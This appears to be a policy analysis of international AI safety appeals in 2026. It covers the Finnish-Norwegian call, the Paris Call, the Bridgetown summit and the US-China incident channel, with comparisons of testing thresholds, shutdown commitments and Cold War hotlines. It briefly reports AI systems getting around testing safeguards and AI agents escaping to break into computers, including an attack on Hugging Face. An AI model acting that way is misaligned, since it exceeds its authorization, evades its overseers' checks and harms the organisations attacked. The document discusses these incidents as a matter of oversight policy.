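The demand on companies is weaker than it sounds, because each company decides how binding the tests in its own protocol are, and the signatories do not promise to pass laws. Testing before deployment would also have missed the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, unless "deployment" includes use inside the company. The signatories had such incidents in mind, since they mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems.

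The launch list has 22 names, which explains why Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders. They represent 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eight of the 20 states belong to the EU. The list includes two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, and none from Latin America.

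Global Issues reported that 32 states and the Commission had joined by November 20, but it did not name the newcomers. The United States, China, Britain and France had not joined at the launch, and it is unclear whether Britain or France has since.

Without the United States and China, the signatories have no direct authority over most frontier developers. But they include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, which make up half of the network of testing institutes. These governments could start work on common standards without anyone's permission. However, the call sets no deadline, budget or penalty, and Hindustan Times notes that it neither creates an agency nor specifies a threshold.

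### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on November 9, President Macron held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that leaders from eight other countries took part, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The list of participants included no official EU representative.

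The result was the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed together. Its signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Evaluation.** They will develop a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, with shared technical standards that make models comparable. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. Results that are not sensitive would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews (2026).
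- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and which risks they know of. They will also support independent evaluations and build ways to shut models down.
- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will exchange information about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control, and improve early-warning systems.

The shutdown commitment is the most concrete of these. In the text the Dutch government published, it extends to training and internal use, so it covers the kind of model that the September call could miss.

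Published counts of the signatories conflict. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but are not on that list. Counting France, nine governments took part, which probably explains why some counts put the number of signatory governments at nine.

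The Canadian office also named ten companies and four other organisations. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The other organisations were LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. Libnanews mentions seven companies, but describes them as participants in the meeting.

On November 20 the UN counted 17 states and 10 AI developers. Three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Either another state and another company joined between those dates, or Macron was counting people rather than states and companies. The two counts can differ because a country can have more than one leader on the list, as one did in September.

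All the original governments except France had already signed the September call, so Paris mainly added companies. But Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and all Chinese developers were missing from the launch list. If Macron's eleven are companies and none has left, at most one of these developers had joined by November 23. Musk, who owns xAI, had asked for a slowdown only weeks before the launch.

In Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges about risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. The Élysée's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

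In a later video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should be denied market access unless they accept the principles of the Paris Call. This is close to Trager's plan for a standards body, except that the condition would apply directly to companies. France could not do it alone, because the EU manages trade policy for all its members, and the EU was not officially at the Paris meeting. But the EU already makes developers evaluate and report on the riskiest models they sell there. Adding a duty to be able to shut down internal models would mean amending an existing law, which is much easier than building a new trade regime.

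### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on November 23. The UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. There was no plan to negotiate a text, and the hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity themselves. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. It is still unclear which states will formally support the appeal, so there is no list of signatories to compare with the other two appeals.

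The main request came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News. But the appeal he announced to reporters at the close asks member states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to allAfrica, and a government could do that by sending a representative to a meeting.

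According to allAfrica, the framework would have six elements. States would agree on safety measures, on ways to test models, and on safeguards and standards. They would also require a minimum of transparency, have independent experts evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and help every country apply the other five elements. Xinhua reports that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Openness about near misses would improve on the American state laws, which mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

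Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own systems, Global Issues reports. In the opening speech, Guterres also rejected a single model for every country and asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM (2026). A test result from Nairobi would then mean the same thing in Oslo, even if Kenya and Norway responded to it differently under their own laws.

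This would be useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the "independent and credible oversight" that Guterres also wants. National systems can supervise the companies in their own countries. But most frontier developers are in two countries, and the framework would give no one else a way to check whether those two supervise them properly.

Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. It did so on testing and incident reports, but the six elements include neither capability thresholds nor the institution that Finland and Norway want states to explore. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, did say participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

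### Money for countries that cannot test models

Much of the discussion in Bridgetown was about countries that lack the means to apply a framework. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six in total. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. If OpenAI sent every government a warning about escaped agents, some would have nobody to act on it.

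The UN panel published a brief on this subject the day before the summit. The panel's scientists want countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI. The UN also supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions.

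Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help pay for such work. In New Delhi in February, according to UN India, he said it was meant to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund now has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the hosts' declaration names no donors.

The $3 billion target is modest. Divided equally among the 118 countries that were absent from the major discussions on AI governance, it comes to about $25 million each. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 800 H100 chips if a country spent nothing on buildings, electricity or staff. Five regional pools would have $600 million each, or about 19,000 chips on the same assumption, so sharing makes more sense. Either amount would be enough to test openly published models but would not give a country access to closed ones.

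Mottley wanted small states to have more power as customers. When asked, she agreed that a company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have a "kill switch" for a company's models. She said a buyer should be able to say "that's it. No more."

The switch would protect a country against a service it had come to depend on. It would do little against agents attacking from abroad, because the victim might not be a customer. The duty to pay would help more against such attacks, but only if a court in Barbados could collect from a company in California.

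Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it should spread faster in developing countries. The two views are compatible if the technology that spreads is well tested. But a government that expects a fund to finance its safety work and receives only the technology would have more to protect without any better means of doing so.

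### How the appeals compare

| Task | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call | Bridgetown framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Testing before deployment | A common framework that covers misuse and loss of control | Common approaches to testing |
| Independent access | Enough access for evaluators to judge risks | Developers support independent evaluations | Independent evaluation and oversight |
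| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one; no level given | No common level | No common level |
| Incident reporting | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Early warnings between governments and companies | Openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| Protection of weights | Not mentioned | No specific commitment | Not among the six elements |
| Ability to stop | AI must stay under human control; no mechanism | Developers build shutdown mechanisms | No common mechanism |
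| Verification | A possible new institution | No inspection body | Oversight, by nobody in particular |

The neglect of model-weight security is surprising, because theft would undermine many of the other proposals. For example, a developer cannot shut down a stolen copy of its model. Even a voluntary text could ask for a minimum level of protection, though governments may prefer to leave security to companies and intelligence services.

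The texts agree on evaluation and incident reporting. A group of states could start with those two subjects, using definitions the testing institutes already share, without first deciding whether the UN needs a new institution.

### Which threshold, and who measures it

The September signatories want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they don't specify what kind. A threshold based on training compute, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, is easy to apply, but it would require a meeting for every large model, even if the model isn't dangerous. A threshold based on an ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, is closer to what states worry about, but someone would have to choose the tests and the score that counts as crossing the threshold.

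OpenAI's uncertainty in August about Astra's hacking abilities raises a further difficulty. If a model crosses a threshold only when tests demonstrate the ability, states would have had no reason to meet. If doubt is enough, they should have met before the call was issued. The signatories would have to choose between these rules, and that choice matters more than the exact score.

It is also undecided who would do the measuring. The proposed institution could read the results of developers and national institutes, but to check those results it would need its own laboratory and access to the models.

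Suppose, using invented numbers, that states agree to meet when a model can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain type. Three laboratories each test the model on 100 randomly chosen tasks. If its true success rate is 45 percent, states should not meet, but each laboratory has an 18 percent chance of seeing it solve 50 or more. If its true rate is 55 percent, they should meet, but each laboratory has a 13 percent chance of seeing it solve fewer than 50. Whether states meet depends heavily on how many laboratories must report that the model solved at least half its tasks.

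| Laboratories that must report a crossing | Chance of an unnecessary meeting (true rate 45 percent) | Chance of missing a crossing (true rate 55 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 45 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Two of three | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| All three | 0.6 percent | 35 percent |

One worrying result should probably be enough to call states together, since an unnecessary meeting does little harm. An unnecessary order to stop training would do far more harm, so it would be sensible to require two laboratories to agree first. Unanimity, which diplomats generally prefer, would miss a third of the models the rule was meant to catch. The laboratories use similar tests, so their errors would partly coincide, and extra laboratories would help less than the table suggests.

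States would also have to decide how quickly to meet and what they could do when they met. With a week's notice, they could discuss whether a model should be released, but they would be too late to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days.

### Whether voluntary texts lead to binding rules

Nobody has to follow any of the three appeals. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The Stack points out that even if states agreed on rules through the UN, the UN would have very limited power to enforce them directly. A voluntary text can also do harm if it lets governments claim to have dealt with a problem.

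Supporters can reply that voluntary texts prepare the way for binding ones. Gill relies on this argument when he describes the framework as something from which countries are supposed to build their own systems. Guterres made a related argument in Geneva in July. According to the United Nations, he said that when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology".

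The record since 2023 partly supports this reply. The EU and several American states later wrote duties like the companies' Seoul promises into law. The companies had promised to produce something specific by a set date, so anyone could check whether they had done it. But the ministers' plan for common thresholds, which depended on governments that had no obligation to continue it, produced none.

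By that standard, the Finnish-Norwegian call is the weakest of the three, because exploring an institution has no deadline and no obvious end. The Bridgetown appeal sets a date, but there is no agreement on what should be produced by then. The Paris Call's public directory of test results would be easy to check, although it has no due date. If the directory appears in 2027 with comparable results for the leading models, the Paris Call will have achieved more than most summit declarations. A directory containing only what each company chose to submit would add little to what companies already publish.

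Some of the signatories can also legislate. The Commission signed the September call, and it could propose extending the EU's reporting duties to models that companies use only internally. The Paris signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that a clear and predictable regulatory framework is needed, according to A Haber. They would find it awkward to oppose such a law in principle, though they could still object to its details.

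### The British G20 presidency and the one-year deadline

Britain will chair the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the forefront of the G20 discussions and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The government wants to advance international standards while encouraging uses of AI such as research on cancer and dementia.

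The G20's advantage over the three appeals is that both the United States and China belong to it. The two countries already share an AI hotline, but neither signed the call or the Paris text at launch. Of the G20's nineteen countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye signed the September call when it came out, and only Canada and France were on the first Paris list. Since the G20 works by consensus, Burnham would have to persuade governments that had signed neither text at launch.

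The schedule of international meetings could help states meet Guterres's one-year deadline of November 23, 2027. The UN's second Dialogue meets in May of that year, the Geneva summit takes place in June, and the G20 leaders meet in Manchester in November. Diplomats could settle definitions and testing methods at the first two meetings and leave the disputed question of thresholds to the G20 leaders.

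Guterres will have left office by then, but he has promised to recommend the subject to his successor. States had not yet chosen that successor when the Bridgetown summit met. Such deadlines seem to slip easily. Shortly before the summit, for example, states extended the UN talks on autonomous weapons until 2028, Berliner Zeitung reports.

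## What the United States and China have set up

A framework that most of the world accepts by November 2027 will do little for safety if the United States and China ignore it, because they have most of the frontier developers and most of the world's AI computing power. Neither country signed the Finnish and Norwegian call when it came out on September 21, 2026, and four days later they announced their own arrangement.

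### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China first held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold them. China sent officials from its economic planning, internet and industry agencies, among others, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China-US Focus (2024) reports that the talks produced no decisions and no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the failure partly on who attended, and want each delegation to pair senior officials with people who know the technology.

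Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first round. His counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men also handle the two countries' trade disputes, so AI has the attention of powerful officials, but a quarrel about tariffs could easily interrupt the talks.

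The United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House announced this on September 25 in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China published a nearly identical text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Officials had met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

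The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Separately, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government promised to limit the training, release or use of any model.

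### Shenzhen in November, Miami in December

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

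Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. It mentions neither testing nor the incident channel. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, but he did not name any. It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place separately or the presidents' meeting counted as the exchange.

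The most specific news concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase covers every decision and the second only large operations, so it is unclear what the presidents agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

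The understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two governments have not yet written it down, so it is based on one participant's account of what two others said.

The presidents' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States has cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and made innovation in AI one of the summit's main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the hosts saw the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Neither side has announced an AI agreement for Miami, but they could still decide who answers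 the channel, which would require no treaty and very little time.

### What a working channel needs

If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese electricity company's computers, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American machines and might reasonably conclude that the US government had ordered it. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, warns that a government could mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A quick message from Washington could prevent that mistake if Washington knows what has happened, someone in Beijing reads the message, and the Chinese government believes it.

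The United States and the Soviet Union took 25 years to build a system for exchanging urgent messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the governments set up a direct teleprinter line, which operators tested every hour. The line made delivery faster, but neither government was required to use it. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

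In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for naval ships and aircraft that met at sea, and agreed to meet yearly to review what had gone wrong. In 1988 they opened permanent centres in both capitals, staffed day and night, and agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead.

The United States and China have a poorer record. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline for disputes about those requests, but the ministers' dialogue supporting the agreement lapsed within a few years. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the line was working.

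| Element | What Washington and Moscow agreed | What is public about the AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | An unexplained event that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war (1971) | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Staff | Centres in both capitals, open day and night (1988) | Bessent and He lead the talks; nobody has said who runs the channel |
| Deadline | Immediately after an accident (1971); 24 hours before a missile launch (1988) | Bessent expects prompt warnings; no number of hours |
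| Information to share | Planned date, launch area and impact area of a missile (1988) | Nothing specific |
| Review afterwards | A yearly meeting (1972) | The dialogue could do it, but has no fixed schedule |

The AI channel is roughly where the Washington-Moscow teleprinter line was in 1963, except that it has no hourly tests. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would warrant an alert. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that this was still unsettled. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert.

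The definition is the most urgent of these, because officials on duty can't meet a deadline if they don't know what to report. It would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since one of those led the attack on Hugging Face. It should probably be based on effects. For example, it could cover any case in which AI agents acting without orders enter computers in the other country without permission. Officials could apply that rule without first agreeing on how capable or dangerous the model is.

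Deadlines for warning the other government are harder for AI than they were for missiles. A government knows when its own forces are about to launch a missile, but it usually learns about escaped AI agents from a company, and the company may not know about them itself, as OpenAI's late alarm in July showed. Even if Washington promised to warn Beijing within an hour of finding out, the warning could arrive two weeks after the attack, because California gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, and then only to a state office. The promise would be much more useful if developers had to tell the federal government about attacks on foreign computers within a few hours.

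The two governments also need to decide what goes into an alert. The recipient would want to know which machines the agents used, how they got in and whether they are still active. The sender could provide this without sharing model weights or training methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Some distrust would remain, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. During the Cold War, each side could check many of the other's notices with its own radar and satellites, but outside investigators would need to see an AI company's records to check whether its agents acted on their own.

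After Shenzhen, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, as Frudd reports. Incidents involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in Australia had already shown that this was wrong. His remark was discouraging because the American side of the channel will need officials who are willing to report accidents at American companies.

### What each government says it wants

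Trump wants to keep the American lead in AI, which he put at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News, and he added that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Before the September summit, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

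By November his tone had changed a little. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But VOA reports that in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible if he would accept rules negotiated with Xi but reject rules from an international body. That would fit his government's vote against the UN's scientific panel and its willingness to set up a channel with Beijing.

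Xi speaks mostly about control. "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good," he said at the White House, and he wanted its development "always under human control". He also asked the two countries to work together to prevent misuse. But he has not said what human control would require of a Chinese developer. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked companies to slow the development of frontier AI, Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused him of fearmongering to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

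Each government therefore suspected that a slowdown was a trick to benefit the other. An agreement that clearly burdens both equally might avoid this suspicion, but it would be hard to design while the United States is so far ahead in chips.

Chips are also what the two governments disagree about most. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Bessent wants the restrictions to stay. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should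 involve humans, Bessent says*, he considers American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Experts disagree about how chip export controls affect the safety talks. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes makes technical cooperation harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude chips from the talks, along with open models and access to American models. They want a modest exchange, without negotiations, about cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and unreliable systems.

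Their advice suits the incident channel well, because both countries gain from avoiding a misunderstanding and neither has to give anything up. It would not work for a limit on training. Inspectors would enforce such a limit mainly by counting chips, and China is unlikely to let foreigners count its chips while the United States is trying to reduce how many it has.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

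While it talks to Washington, China is also building its own organisation, WAICO, based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and the founding members signed up a year later. By late November 2026 it had 37 members, mostly developing countries, including Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

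WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation, so it has more legal standing than a summit or a declaration, though some of the 37 may have signed its founding agreement without yet ratifying it. Its declared purpose is "AI for All", which The Standard describes as inclusive governance that keeps Western companies from monopolising the technology. This is mainly a mandate for access and development. China has not presented WAICO as an inspectorate, and there is no public sign that the organisation could test a frontier model or order a developer to stop.

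Writing in Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing, the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposed a much larger role for WAICO. It would harmonise safety standards, monitor whether states comply, run a shared pool of computing power and use richer members' contributions to pay for technology transfer. Every state would have an equal vote, and military AI would need separate treaties. Equal votes would protect smaller members less than they seem to, because China would probably supply most of the pool's chips and models.

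The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which has grown to 26 signatories since December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chains for AI and reduce dependence on China. The Standard's own examples undercut its comparison of Pax Silica and WAICO to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration, with no duty to defend anyone, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia and Singapore signed Pax Silica's latest declaration in November. Within days, Australia had agreed to an AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister was talking to Beijing about AI in health care and manufacturing. Many governments evidently want to deal with both sides, and WAICO's growth from 29 members to 37 in four months is better evidence of that than of support for Chinese rules.

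### Whether the two should go first

Amodei argues that serious regulation of frontier AI needs cooperation between the United States and China. He is probably right, because a limit that binds only one of them encourages the other to pull ahead. Two governments can also move faster than 190. Trump and Xi announced a channel about four months after agreeing to talk, while the UN took far longer to produce its panel's first report. The present US government also seems willing to make only bilateral deals.

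Huang replies that bilateral coordination cannot solve the problem alone, because much of the harm falls on other countries. Even if the channel had existed in June 2026 and worked perfectly, it would not have required the United States to warn Australia about OpenAI's agent. Two rivals that both want to keep competing could also agree to spare each other's power grids and leave everyone else's exposed. The United States and China also don't control the whole chip supply chain, so a stricter agreement would need other countries' help.

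Nuclear diplomacy partly supports each side. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments then obtained changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The superpowers' agreement made the treaty possible, but they needed other states to join, so those states could ask for something in return. The disarmament promise has since disappointed many of them, so they would have reason to ask for more precise terms on AI.

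Starting with the incident channel therefore makes sense, because the greatest danger there is a misunderstanding between the two countries, and others lose nothing by being left out. China Daily quotes a commentator who would begin with a similar list of shared risks, including crisis communication, attacks by non-state groups and the protection of critical infrastructure. The argument for leaving others out is much weaker for testing standards and thresholds, because other governments would have to apply them and several have testing institutes that could help write them.

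The channel could also serve other countries. After the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, Britain, West Germany, France and others signed similar ones with Moscow. For AI, Washington and Beijing could include other countries more quickly by promising to also warn a third country's computer emergency team whenever either learns of escaped agents in that country's computers.
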